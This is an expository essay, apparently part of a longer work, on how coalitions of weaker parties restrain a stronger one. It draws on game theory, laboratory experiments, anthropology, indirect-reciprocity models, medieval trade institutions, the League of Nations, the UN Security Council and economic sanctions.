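A ruler who expects both groups to resist would end up with 0 instead of 6, so he leaves them alone.

Nearly everyone is patient enough for this, but the groups may disagree about what counts as abuse, and B profits from deciding that A's complaint isn't serious. Weingast therefore treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. A constitution or a pact between leading factions can help by settling in advance which acts both groups will resist.

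One of his cases is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Many Tories had supported the Crown when it acted against their rivals, the Whigs, but James II then turned on the Tories too. Leaders of both parties joined against him, and the Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a monarch must not do. William of Orange also landed with a large Dutch army, so the case is not a clean test of the theory.

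An agreed line makes joint resistance easier to expect, but the ruler can still go on abusing A if everyone expects B to stand aside regardless of what the constitution forbids. Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can also exploit repeated interaction by making B the next victim if B helps A. B then has to worry that A, now the favoured group, will do nothing.

### Divide and rule in the laboratory

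Cason and Mui tested the game on 522 students, in groups of one leader and two responders. The instructions used neutral labels, such as "Person 1" and "earnings square". Some groups changed every round, while others stayed together for eight rounds, for fifty, or until a roll of an eight-sided die ended the game. In some sessions, the responders could first tell each other privately whether they intended to resist, but these messages were not binding.

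Few leaders went on trying to abuse both responders. Those who tried it in the first ten rounds met joint resistance 69 per cent of the time, and after that about 95 per cent of abuses were of the divide-and-rule kind. The results after round 20 were as follows:

| | Rounds with abuse, no messages | Rounds with abuse, messages | Divide-and-rule abuses that both resisted, no messages | Divide-and-rule abuses that both resisted, messages |
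|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same group for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Same group until the die ended the game | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Repetition alone helped less than the theory would suggest. In the repeated game closest to Weingast's, which ended at random, abuse was not significantly rarer than among groups that changed every round. Messages alone reduced abuse about as much as the best form of repetition did, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

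If everyone were selfish, messages between people who meet only once should make no difference, because the favoured responder would never resist and nobody would believe a promise to do so. Cason and Mui's explanation is that some people dislike the abuse enough to give up money to stop it, and that messages let them identify themselves. The favoured responder's message mattered most. When both responders said they would resist, both did so in 48 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the version of the game. When only the victim said so, both resisted in fewer than 4 per cent of cases.

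Leaders often punished responders who showed solidarity. In 22 of the eight-round games, the favoured responder resisted in the first round but the game still settled into abuse. In 18 of those games, the leader made that responder the next victim. Cason and Mui therefore ran a version in which responders swapped labels at random every round, so that leaders couldn't tell who had resisted. This protected responders much as a secret ballot protects voters. Favoured responders resisted 30 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 per cent.

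In the early experiments, responders' messages could only state what they intended to do. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) let responders write freely, and successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) replaced each player with a group and found the same rates of abuse and resistance. That makes the results slightly more relevant to parties and governments, which also decide as groups.

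Still, among the groups that stayed together for fifty rounds and could send messages, the rate of abuse ranged from 10 per cent in one session to 94 per cent in another. The students also risked only a little money and could rely on their messages staying private, whereas a real ruler has good reason to read his subjects' messages.

### Foragers who dominate their leaders

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm (1993) argued that people in small societies without rulers create their equality on purpose. On his account, followers join together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them, which reverses the usual hierarchy. According to SIUE's *BOEHM*, a university study guide, they do this because, although they would like to dominate others, they care more about not being dominated themselves. Anthropologists have often attributed this equality to a society's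 way of life. People who move often and store little food, for example, give a would-be chief little to control. Boehm objected that such equality exists in many different settings.

The group usually begins with criticism and ridicule. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the !Kung of the Kalahari belittled the meat a successful hunter brought home, so that he would not think of himself as a chief. If a bully persists, people may ignore his orders, shun him, move away without him or drive him out. In rare cases they kill him. Lee recorded that one !Kung community ambushed a man who had killed several people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after his death men and women stabbed the body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility. This would also have made it hard to single out one killer for revenge.

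Ridicule is useful because people give up very little by joining in the laughter, and the laughter shows everyone else how many people disapprove. By the time the group considers anything dangerous, its members already have a good idea of who is on their side.

Boehm's survey covered 48 societies, from small foraging bands to settled chiefdoms. It is good evidence that people in many places use these sanctions and know what they are for. It is weaker evidence that the sanctions cause the equality, because it doesn't compare otherwise similar societies with and without them. The equality could also arise because people who can leave are hard to dominate. In a passage included in P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*, Boehm writes that he based his interpretation on existing egalitarian societies, and not only on foragers, so applying it to prehistory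 is an extrapolation. The equality often did not extend to women.

The strongest man in a band is also not very strong compared with the rest of the band combined. He has to sleep, and a much weaker person can kill him with a poisoned arrow. A king with a loyal army is much harder to stop, so we can't infer from the foragers' success that subjects can restrain a king.

### What a coalition of the weak needs

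Unless weak parties can use force, they need to be able to withhold something the strong party wants. If the raider gained only 0.1 a year from each partner, it would take five years of a full boycott for it to lose more than the 4 it extorts, again ignoring delay. If it gained less than about 0.05 and had a discount factor of 0.9, even a permanent boycott would not deter it. A king who lives on merchants' tolls has to listen to them, but he may be able to ignore them if he owns a rich silver mine. Similarly, powerful AI systems might one day need little from people.

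The weak also need to agree on what they will punish. In 1261 merchants from five Flemish towns agreed to boycott any English wool seller who cheated one of them and would not make amends, and each town appointed a man to judge the complaints. When Bruges made peace with the Hansa in 1360, the parties wrote the new privileges in enough detail to rule out one-sided readings. But a ruler who knows exactly what will be punished can do any harm that falls just short of it.

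An agreement won't hold if its members gain by deserting. Suppose that three partners keep trading with the strong raider, and that the six loyal ones stop trading with them as well. Each deserter keeps 1 a year from trade with the raider but loses 6 from trade with the loyal parties. To keep all three, the raider would have to pay them a total of more than 15 a year, far more than the 4 it gains from a raid. But each loyal party would also lose another 3 a year. The six can bear these losses only if the threat usually deters desertion, and they still have to overcome second-order free riding to make the threat believable.

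Finally, the coalition has to survive the strong party's first attack. A ruler could rob the merchants in his town, but the people who called the embargo were in other towns, beyond his reach. He could not easily attack those towns either, because stone castles favoured defenders until the fifteenth century. The ruler in Weingast's game needs to crush only one of the two groups, because neither can stop him alone. The strong raider would have to conquer three of its nine partners and keep their trade, which would leave six, too few for a two-year boycott to work. A larger coalition could lose more members and still restrain the strong party, but each member would have more reason to think that the others could manage without it.

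## Telling punishment from aggression

A coalition can restrain a strong party only if its members agree that the strong party did wrong, and they may not be able to tell from what they see. Suppose a trader watches one party seize another's cargo. The seizure could be a raid, but the party could also be taking back stolen goods or retaliating for an earlier seizure. A refusal to trade is just as ambiguous. Bystanders can't condemn every seizure or refusal to trade, because some are punishments, but if they excuse anyone who claims to be punishing a wrong, every raider will make that claim.

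### Judging an act by its target

Researchers study this problem through indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. In the usual model, a donor can give up c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit b. Others see what the donor did and revise their opinion of the donor, which affects whether they later help the donor.

The simplest way to judge donors is image scoring, under which helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is unstable. People are supposed to refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation, but by refusing they get a bad reputation themselves. If a donor gives up c = 1 to provide a benefit of b = 5, refusing a known cheat saves the donor 1 but may lose them 5 later, when someone refuses to help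 them. A selfish person would therefore help the cheat, who then goes unpunished.

In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden described a rule based on standing, under which it is wrong to refuse help to someone in good standing but not to someone in bad standing. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later examined every rule that labels a person good or bad according to whether they helped someone and how both parties were labelled before. They combined each rule with every policy on whom to help, which gave 4,096 strategies. Eight of these, now known as the "leading eight", sustain full cooperation and keep out cheats, provided that everyone always agrees on the labels.

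Under all eight, helping a good person earns a good label and refusing one earns a bad label. A good person can also refuse a bad one and stay good, which *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls "justified punishment". The eight differ only in how they treat other dealings with bad people. Two of them, simple standing and stern judging, ignore the donor's own label and are easy to compare with image scoring:

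| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good person | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good person | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad person | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad person | Bad | Good | Good |

Stern judging has a metanorm built in, because anyone who helps an offender becomes an offender too.

Real people may not give punishers as much credit as these rules require. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither good nor bad in indirect reciprocity*, found that people shown everyday scenarios withheld their opinion of a justified refusal, judging it neither good nor bad. A party that boycotts the raider may therefore keep its good name without improving it.

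Refusing to cooperate with offenders is also often enough punishment. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, concluded that once people have reputations, accepting a loss to harm offenders makes a population better off only under a narrow range of conditions. A community could therefore allow anyone to refuse to cooperate with an offender, but treat every seizure as aggression unless a judge has approved it. Bystanders would then have to decide in fewer cases whether an act was punishment or aggression.

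### How one disagreement spreads

People who apply the same rule can still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose everyone uses stern judging and thinks well of everyone else, except that Ana wrongly believes Ben is a cheat.

1. Ana refuses to help Ben. She believes she has justly refused a cheat, but the others think she has wronged an honest man, and now consider her bad.
2. Carl refuses to help Ana. The others approve, but Ana considers herself good, so she now thinks Carl is bad.
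3. Dora helps Carl. The others approve again, but Ana thinks Dora has helped an offender, which makes Dora bad too.

After three meetings, Ana thinks badly of three honest people and everyone else thinks badly of her, although all of them followed the rule. Under simple standing, she would still have thought badly of Ben and Carl, but not of Dora.

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations in which each person kept a private list of who was good and misread 5 per cent of the acts they saw. Under stern judging, the labels eventually became random. Under another of the leading eight rules, its followers came to consider everyone bad. Under four of the eight, including stern judging, followers considered people who never helped anyone to be good between 31 and 50 per cent of the time, because a bad person could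 earn a good label by refusing to help another bad person.

Hilbe and colleagues then let people choose between following one of the eight rules, always helping and never helping, by copying whoever was doing well. Only one of the eight, consistent standing, did well against both alternatives. Under this rule, exactly one action earns a good label in any situation. Even so, people rarely cooperated more than about 65 per cent of the time.

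Giving people the benefit of the doubt can make matters worse, because one observer may pardon an act that others condemn, which adds to their disagreements. For one of the eight rules, Schmid and colleagues found that a 5 per cent rate of misreading led followers to consider each other bad 11.6 per cent of the time, since early mistakes caused later ones. When observers also pardoned a random 5 per cent of the acts they would have condemned, that figure rose to 12.5 per cent, and the share of constant defectors they considered good rose from 7.5 to 13.9 per cent.

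It may help more to let people cooperate with suspected offenders without losing their own good name. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* finds this crucial when people judge privately, though only half of the leading eight norms allow it. The simulations by Hilbe and colleagues don't entirely support this, since consistent standing did best even though it condemns a good person who helps a bad one. Still, the finding gives the ten traders a reason to be careful with metanorms, because a party that keeps trading with an accused raider may be free riding or may honestly doubt the accusation.

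Another possible remedy is for actors to rate each other on a scale with more than two grades, so that one doubtful report lowers a reputation without ruining it. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* finds that such ratings can keep cooperation stable where labels of only "good" and "bad" fail.

The people in these models also never talk to one another. Ana could have asked Carl what he knew about Ben, and that conversation, or a verdict everyone accepted, might have ended the trouble at the start. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules which fail when information is private may work well when people share and discuss what they know.

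### Law as a shared classification

People who saw the same thing may disagree about whether it was wrong. Hadfield and Weingast's 2012 account of law starts from this kind of disagreement. A delivery three days late may ruin a buyer who keeps no stock but hardly bother one with a full warehouse. If each buyer decides privately what counts as cheating, other buyers can't tell when to join a boycott, and the seller can't tell how to avoid one.

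The model has one seller and two buyers, and boycotts are the only punishment. Suppose each buyer pays 10 per period and proper delivery costs the seller 6, so the seller earns 4 from each. Sometimes the seller can cheat one buyer and save the 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-period boycott by the victim takes 3.6 from the seller, but a boycott by both buyers takes 7.2, which is more than the seller saves by cheating and therefore enough to deter it.

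The other buyer has lost nothing and needs a reason to join. Suppose a proper delivery is worth 20 to each buyer, and an undeterred seller would cheat each of them one time in five. Buying is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 on average, and a buyer gives this up by boycotting for one period. Now suppose that some institution, such as a court or a council of elders, publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. Let r be the share of wrongs, as this buyer sees them, that the institution also calls wrongs. Deterring them is worth r × 0.2 × 20 = 4r in every later period, so a buyer who expects the boycott to secure this should join if

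4r × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6, or r ≥ 1/6.

The institution therefore doesn't have to agree with the buyer very often. It needs no power of its own either, because the buyers do all the punishing. If one buyer stays out, the seller and the other buyer conclude that the classification no longer serves that buyer's interests, and they stop expecting boycotts. Each buyer joins in order to keep that expectation alive. (A buyer who doubts that the other will join needs a somewhat higher r.)

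Hadfield and Weingast derive several features of law from what the buyers need. The classification has to be public, so everyone can predict which acts will lead to a boycott. It has to be general and fairly stable, because nobody can list every future dispute and buyers have to judge whether it will protect them later. When people read the rules differently, someone has to give a single final answer, and that person should have no stake in the result. The process also has to be open to new arguments and evidence, because only the buyer without a warehouse can explain why three days mattered.

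This gives decentralised enforcement something like a court without police. The five Flemish towns of 1261 had something similar in the men they appointed to judge complaints. But the model leaves out much of the difficulty the ten traders face. Its boycott needs both buyers, so neither can leave it to the other. Five boycotters were enough against the original raider, so some of the traders could leave the boycott to others. Hadfield and Weingast show that such an order can sustain itself, but they don't show how people would create one.

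The order also does not have to be fair to everyone. The classification of wrongs must serve the people whose help is needed to enforce it. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if two members of an elite can deter the seller alone, the model does not require the rules to protect a peasant. A party that matters little to the boycott therefore has reason to worry about what the others will call a wrong.

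### When people punish cooperators

People sometimes punish those who did nothing wrong, even when they can see exactly what everyone did. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target, and players never learned who had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues called punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

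Students in Boston did the least of this and those in Muscat the most. Eight of the cities, from least to most antisocial punishment, gave these average contributions out of 20 tokens:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
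| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Punishment led to an at least weakly significant rise in contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and no significant change in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Within the same city, groups with one more point of antisocial punishment on average also contributed about 1.3 tokens less. People who expect to be punished for giving a lot as well as for giving a little have less reason to give more.

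Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. In most cities, players who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. They couldn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Other players may have resented people who made them look selfish, or disliked anyone who stood out. Some may have hoped to push a fairly generous player to give even more.

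Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes a commentary in which the economist Herbert Gintis linked low levels of antisocial punishment to democracy, but notes that China is a clear exception. One group of students per city can't represent a whole country, and 16 places are too few to separate the effect of the rule of law from that of wealth and other related factors. The experiment is better evidence that the power to punish can be useless without some agreement about what deserves punishment.

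### Feuds, false accusers and majorities

A feud can continue when both sides believe they are only punishing the other. One reason is that people underestimate the force of their own blows. In a 2003 experiment, Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues asked pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's fingers with the same force they had just felt. The force rose by about 38 per cent a turn, or about fivefold in five turns, because people feel a push they make less strongly than one they receive. People could easily make the same honest mistake with insults and killings, though the experiment tested only finger presses.

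A verdict can stop a feud by settling which attack was the punishment, so that the other side has nothing to avenge. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police. If a court declared a killer a full outlaw, anyone could kill him without owing his family compensation, and anyone who sheltered him committed an offence. This system worked only while no family was strong enough to ignore the courts. By the 1220s a few families controlled most of the chieftaincies, and they fought one another for about forty years until the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler.

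A party can also use a court to attack a rival. If the nine believe every accusation, anyone can get a rival boycotted by inventing a raid. Classical Athens discouraged false accusations by fining prosecutors 1,000 drachmas in most public cases if they won less than a fifth of the jurors' votes. Such fines can also deter honest victims. Suppose a victim of the raider could recover 4, but has only a 60 per cent chance of proving the case and must pay 6 if it fails. The expected gain is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, so a higher fine would deter the victim. A liar facing the same fine of 6, with a 10 per cent chance of success, would go ahead only if ruining the rival were worth more than 54. The fine deters liars far more than victims, but only because the judge is more likely to accept a true accusation than a false one.

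A majority can punish someone without accusing them of anything. In 482 BC the Athenians voted to exile the politician Aristides for ten years under a procedure called ostracism, which required no charge. According to Plutarch, who wrote nearly six centuries later, a voter who couldn't write and didn't recognise Aristides asked him to write "Aristides" on the ballot. The voter was tired of hearing him called "the Just". The story may be invented, but students in several of the 16 cities seem to have had a similar motive when they punished people who cooperated.

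The majority may also be smaller than it looks. In experiments that Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy reported in 2009, people went along with a group's dubious verdict on some wines. They then criticised a lone dissenter when others could see their ratings, but not when the ratings were private. They seem to have punished dissent to show that their own agreement was sincere. Several of the nine traders might likewise privately doubt that the raider was guilty and still denounce anyone who voiced the same doubt.

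The traders could protect dissent by letting a party that thought the verdict wrong argue for reopening the case without losing its good standing, even if they expected it to keep up the boycott in the meantime.

### What mistakes cost the ten traders

Each of the other nine parties loses an average of 4/9, or about 0.44, a year to the raider's yearly demand for 4. Suppose boycotts end these demands, but each party has a 5 per cent chance each year of being wrongly boycotted by the others for a year. Each of the nine then loses an average of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 a year as a target. It also joins an average of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 wrongful boycotts a year, losing 1 each time. Its total loss is 0.90 a year, about twice what it lost to the threats. The boycotts leave the nine better off only if the error rate is below about 2.5 per cent.

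The comparison is worse for the group as a whole, because the raider's demand only moves 4 from one party to another, while each wrongful boycott destroys 18. Threats also make people spend on guards and invest less, so a slightly higher error rate might still be tolerable. But a community can easily harm itself more by punishing badly than the offenders harmed it.

Better evidence reduces the damage. Suppose each wrongful boycott results from one witness's mistake, and the traders start requiring two witnesses. If the witnesses err independently, the error rate falls from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, but it doesn't fall if both repeat the same rumour. If each witness notices half of all real raids, the traders will convict one raider in four instead of one in two, so they need longer boycotts. A three-year boycott is then enough to deter a patient raider, and each party loses only about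 0.14 a year to errors.

### Punishing a whole group

When nobody can tell which member of a group did wrong, punishing the whole group can work well. In much of medieval Europe, merchants lent money and sold on credit to strangers from distant towns, under what Greif has called the community responsibility system. If a debtor went home without paying, the lender's court asked the debtor's town to make him pay. If the town refused, the court could seize the goods of any merchant from that town within its reach. A charter that Henry I of England granted to London around 1130 allowed Londoners to do this.

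The system relied on the town's knowledge of its own people. Suppose a borrower gains 4 by disappearing, and whoever finds him can take 10 from him. If the lender has a 10 per cent chance of finding him, the borrower's expected loss is 1. If his home town has a 90 per cent chance, his expected loss is 9, well above his gain, so he is deterred. The town has good reason to look for him, because its other merchants will lose their goods if it doesn't. The lender doesn't need to know the borrower's name, only his home town.

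Greif argues that the system declined in the late thirteenth century partly because of its success. As trade and towns grew, merchants could more easily lie about where they came from, and it became harder for a town to watch all its members. Disputes also interrupted the trade of merchants who owed nothing. In 1275 an English statute forbade seizing the goods of English merchants for debts they neither owed nor had guaranteed.

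Group liability works much less well when members can't control one another. If an army burns a village whenever somebody fires on its soldiers, and somebody is likely to fire anyway, a villager who doesn't shoot faces almost the same risk as one who does. He may even decide that joining the fighters is safer. An enemy of the village could also provoke the army into burning it by firing a shot from one of its houses.

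Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, adopted in 1949 to protect civilians in wartime, forbids punishing a protected person for an offence "he or she has not personally committed". It also bans collective penalties and reprisals against protected people and their property. The drafters had the Second World War in mind. In 1942, after Czechoslovak agents fatally wounded the Nazi official Reinhard Heydrich, German forces shot 173 men of the village of Lidice, which had played no part in the attack. The Red Cross's later commentary on the article supports the ban on moral grounds and also on the practical ground that such measures tended to strengthen resistance instead of ending it.

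The medieval courts also punished innocent people, so they differ from the German forces partly in degree. But the courts took goods instead of lives, asked the debtor's town to act first, and followed a rule that merchants knew before they travelled. A merchant who lost his goods could also try to recover their value from the debtor through his own town's court. Without a way to recover losses, even mild group liability makes some people bear the penalty for what others did.

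When a court can't tell which of several people who look alike committed a crime, it usually punishes none of them. In 2009 a Malaysian judge acquitted identical twins of drug trafficking, which carried a mandatory death sentence, because the prosecution couldn't prove which twin had committed the crime. The acquittal spared the innocent twin but also freed the guilty one. Offenders who could always avoid conviction this way would have little to fear from such courts. Copies of one AI system could present the same difficulty.

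Part of the solution is to make members distinguishable in advance and to punish anyone who prevents this. In Britain, if a camera catches a speeding car, the registered keeper must tell the police who was driving. A keeper who refuses commits an offence, so he is punished for his own silence rather than for somebody else's speeding. The ten traders could similarly require every ship to carry a registered mark and every owner to record who commanded it. They could then punish an owner who hid the captain's name after a raid, while letting the owners of similar ships go on trading.

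## Joint punishment among states

States are the closest real counterpart to the ten traders. Nearly 200 of them trade and make treaties with one another, no ruler stands above them, and a few are strong enough to rob most of the rest. Twice in the twentieth century, governments tried to make every state responsible for punishing an attack on any other, an arrangement known as collective security.

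### The League and the Security Council

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, was the first to try joint punishment among states. Under Article 16 of its Covenant, a member that went to war without first trying the agreed ways of settling a dispute counted as having attacked all the others. The others promised to cut off all trade and finance with it at once, and to help one another bear the losses. But in 1921 the League's Assembly resolved that each member would decide for itself whether anyone had broken the Covenant, so a member that preferred to keep trading could decide that no one had.

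The League of Nations could restrain a weak state. Greece invaded Bulgaria in 1925, then withdrew and paid compensation when the League's Council told it to. When Italy, a stronger state, invaded Ethiopia in 1935, about fifty members agreed to stop lending it money, selling it arms and buying its goods. But they kept selling it oil, and Britain let Italian troopships through the Suez Canal. Britain and France hoped for Italy's help against Germany, and the United States, the largest oil producer, had never joined the League. Italy completed its conquest in May 1936, and the members dropped their sanctions two months later. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later said that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week.

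Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence. The drafters had good reason to include threats, since Germany had taken the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938 without a battle. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. The Charter permits self-defence, so a state may announce that it will fight back if attacked. But "force" in Article 2(4) usually means armed force. The conference that drafted the Charter rejected a Brazilian proposal to cover economic pressure too, so a government that threatens its neighbour with ruinous tariffs does not break this rule.

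Chapter VII of the UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for enforcement. The Council first decides whether there has been a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order all members to cut economic and diplomatic ties with the offender, and can authorise force if that is not enough. Unlike the League's members, UN members cannot lawfully substitute their own judgment for the Council's. In 1992, for example, the Council ordered every state to impose aviation, arms and diplomatic sanctions on Libya over the bombing of two airliners. Libya later handed over the suspects in one of the bombings, and the Council lifted the sanctions in 2003.

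A UN Security Council decision to punish a state needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it, even when that member is the accused. The day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion. The General Assembly then voted 141 to 5 to demand a withdrawal, but such resolutions are not binding. Dozens of governments imposed sanctions on their own, but China and India bought more Russian oil, and Russia was still fighting three years later.

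Defenders of the veto usually argue that the great powers would not have joined the UN without it, and that trying to force one of them to obey could start a world war. Both points are plausible, and the League's experience without the United States supports the first. But because of the veto, the Council cannot punish the five states with the greatest power to threaten others, or any smaller state that one of the five chooses to shield.

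### Law enforced by exclusion

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that law can work without a police force, by denying offenders the benefits of cooperation, and that outsiders can do this. They are replying to sceptics, who have long argued that international law isn't really law because no police force enforces it. They use "outcasting" to mean a boycott that the law itself authorises. The postal treaty of 1947, for instance, let countries stop exchanging mail with one that obstructed the passage of other countries' mail.

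The arrangements differ in who does the punishing and on what conditions:

| Arrangement | Who withholds cooperation | Ruling needed first? | Must the penalty match the wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary countermeasures between states | The injured state, if it wishes | No | Yes |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | The injured state, if it wishes | Yes | Yes |
| International Coffee Organization | All members | Yes | No |
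| Treaty on trade in endangered species | All members, as a duty | No | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | All members, as a duty | Yes | No |

When uninjured states join in a punishment, the rules nearly always require a ruling first. Hathaway and Shapiro explain that cooperation could quickly break down if every state punished wrongs done to others on its own judgment, much as Ana's one mistaken belief set her against people who had done nothing wrong. The treaty on endangered species needs no ruling because a customs officer only has to check whether a shipment has the right permit.

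When a government tortures its citizens, an exact tit for tat would be absurd, because other governments would have to torture their own. The Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, can instead suspend or expel a member. It expelled Russia in March 2022. This hurt some of the people the Convention was supposed to protect, because Russians lost the right to take new abuses by their government to the European Court of Human Rights.

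Exclusion has little effect on a state that is already isolated. Hathaway and Shapiro's *Outcasting* gives the example of Burma under its military government, from which other states had few benefits left to withdraw. Exclusion can also hurt the states imposing it more than the state they exclude, if that state is important enough to them. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend $21 million a year of its own trade obligations. But the United States supplied 58 per cent of Antigua's imports, and Antigua had not used the right when the paper appeared.

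The WTO has a court but no joint punishment. Only the injured state may retaliate, so other members could not punish the United States on Antigua's behalf. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting a country in Antigua's position transfer its right to retaliate to another member, which would have let a stronger state do the punishing and profit from it. The members did not adopt the idea. The court has since become weaker because the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeals body could no longer hear cases. A state that loses can now appeal and leave the case unresolved.

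### How often sanctions work

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled the best-known record of economic sanctions. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what was demanded, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 40 of 115 episodes between 1914 and 1990, or just over a third. A later edition with 174 episodes found about the same rate.

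In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, or 4 per cent of all the cases. He attributed 18 of the others to military force and found that in eight the target had never given in. He classed six as ordinary trade disputes and thought three were too unclear to judge. Much of the disagreement arises because Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, while Hufbauer and his colleagues also counted cases in which sanctions helped alongside it. The ten traders have no army, so Pape's question is closer to theirs, and his finding that sanctions rarely succeed without force is discouraging for them.

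Both counts leave out most of the sanctions that governments threatened but never imposed. As with other threats, the most effective ones are the least likely to be carried out. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that targets often give in before sanctions are imposed, and later researchers found many such cases when they collected data on threats as well as imposed sanctions. Suppose governments threaten sanctions 100 times. In 30 cases the target yields at once, in 20 the threatener drops the matter, and in the other 50 the sanctions go ahead and 17 of them work. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 34 per cent, while the rate for all 100 threats is 47 per cent. The sanctions that go ahead are also the hard cases, because a government that has defied the threat has usually decided that it can bear the loss.

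The correction can also lower the success rate. If the threatener had backed down 45 times and only five targets had yielded at once, the rate for all the threats would be 22 per cent. Counts of threats and sanctions also leave out governments that never considered an invasion because they expected sanctions, although this deterrence is the result that collective security most needs.

Sanctions can also come close to group liability. The sanctions the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 impoverished ordinary Iraqis for more than a decade but left Saddam Hussein in power. The Council has since preferred travel bans, frozen accounts and arms embargoes aimed at particular people and goods. A research group led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert judged that such targeted UN sanctions changed the target's conduct in only about 10 per cent of episodes, but limited what the target could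 do in a little over a quarter.

### Why coalitions hold or split

A government that wants others to join its sanctions has to convince them that it won't drop out later. Political scientist Lisa Martin studied about a hundred sanctions episodes for her book *Coercive Cooperation* (1992). She found that other states cooperated more when the leading state bore a visible loss itself, and when it worked through an international institution.

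Two of her cases from 1982 illustrate the difference. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, Britain sent a fleet and froze Argentine assets, which showed that it was serious. Its partners in the European Community banned Argentine imports, although most of them had no quarrel with Argentina. They could use the ban to bargain with Britain, because they wanted British concessions on the Community's budget and farm prices. When the ban came up for renewal in May, Italy and Ireland dropped out, but the others continued.

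The same year, the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, after the Polish government imposed martial law. The United States went on selling grain to the Soviet Union, so it was asking the Europeans to give up valuable trade while its own farmers kept theirs. European governments told their firms to honour the contracts, and the United States gave way in November.

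The statistics alone could mislead, since governments may turn to institutions mainly when they already expect agreement. The Falklands case suggests that an institution can also create agreement. The Community tied the import ban to its members' other dealings, so a partner that refused to help Britain might have lost something it wanted elsewhere. The ten traders have a similar advantage if they share more than trade, such as a harbour or a fund.

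### Defending against economic coercion

In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese". China, which claims Taiwan, blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed foreign companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Lithuania was too small to retaliate effectively, but it belonged to the European Union, whose market China values. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law in force since December 2023, allows all 27 members to respond together. It has several steps:

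1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines whether a foreign government is using or threatening trade or investment measures to force a political decision. The examination takes four months, according to Invezz's *What is EU's anti-coercion instrument, and can it stop Trump on Greenland?* (2026).
2. The member states vote on whether this is coercion. A finding needs 15 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population.
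3. If they find coercion, the EU asks the foreign government to stop and tries to negotiate.
4. If that fails, the member states also have a say in the response, which can include tariffs and limits on services or investment.

The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* explains that the Commission must lift the measures once the coercion stops, and that the EU may seek reparations. On paper, the law has what the ten traders' boycott needed. It treats a threat as a wrong, requires a verdict before any punishment, and aims to restore what the victim was entitled to.

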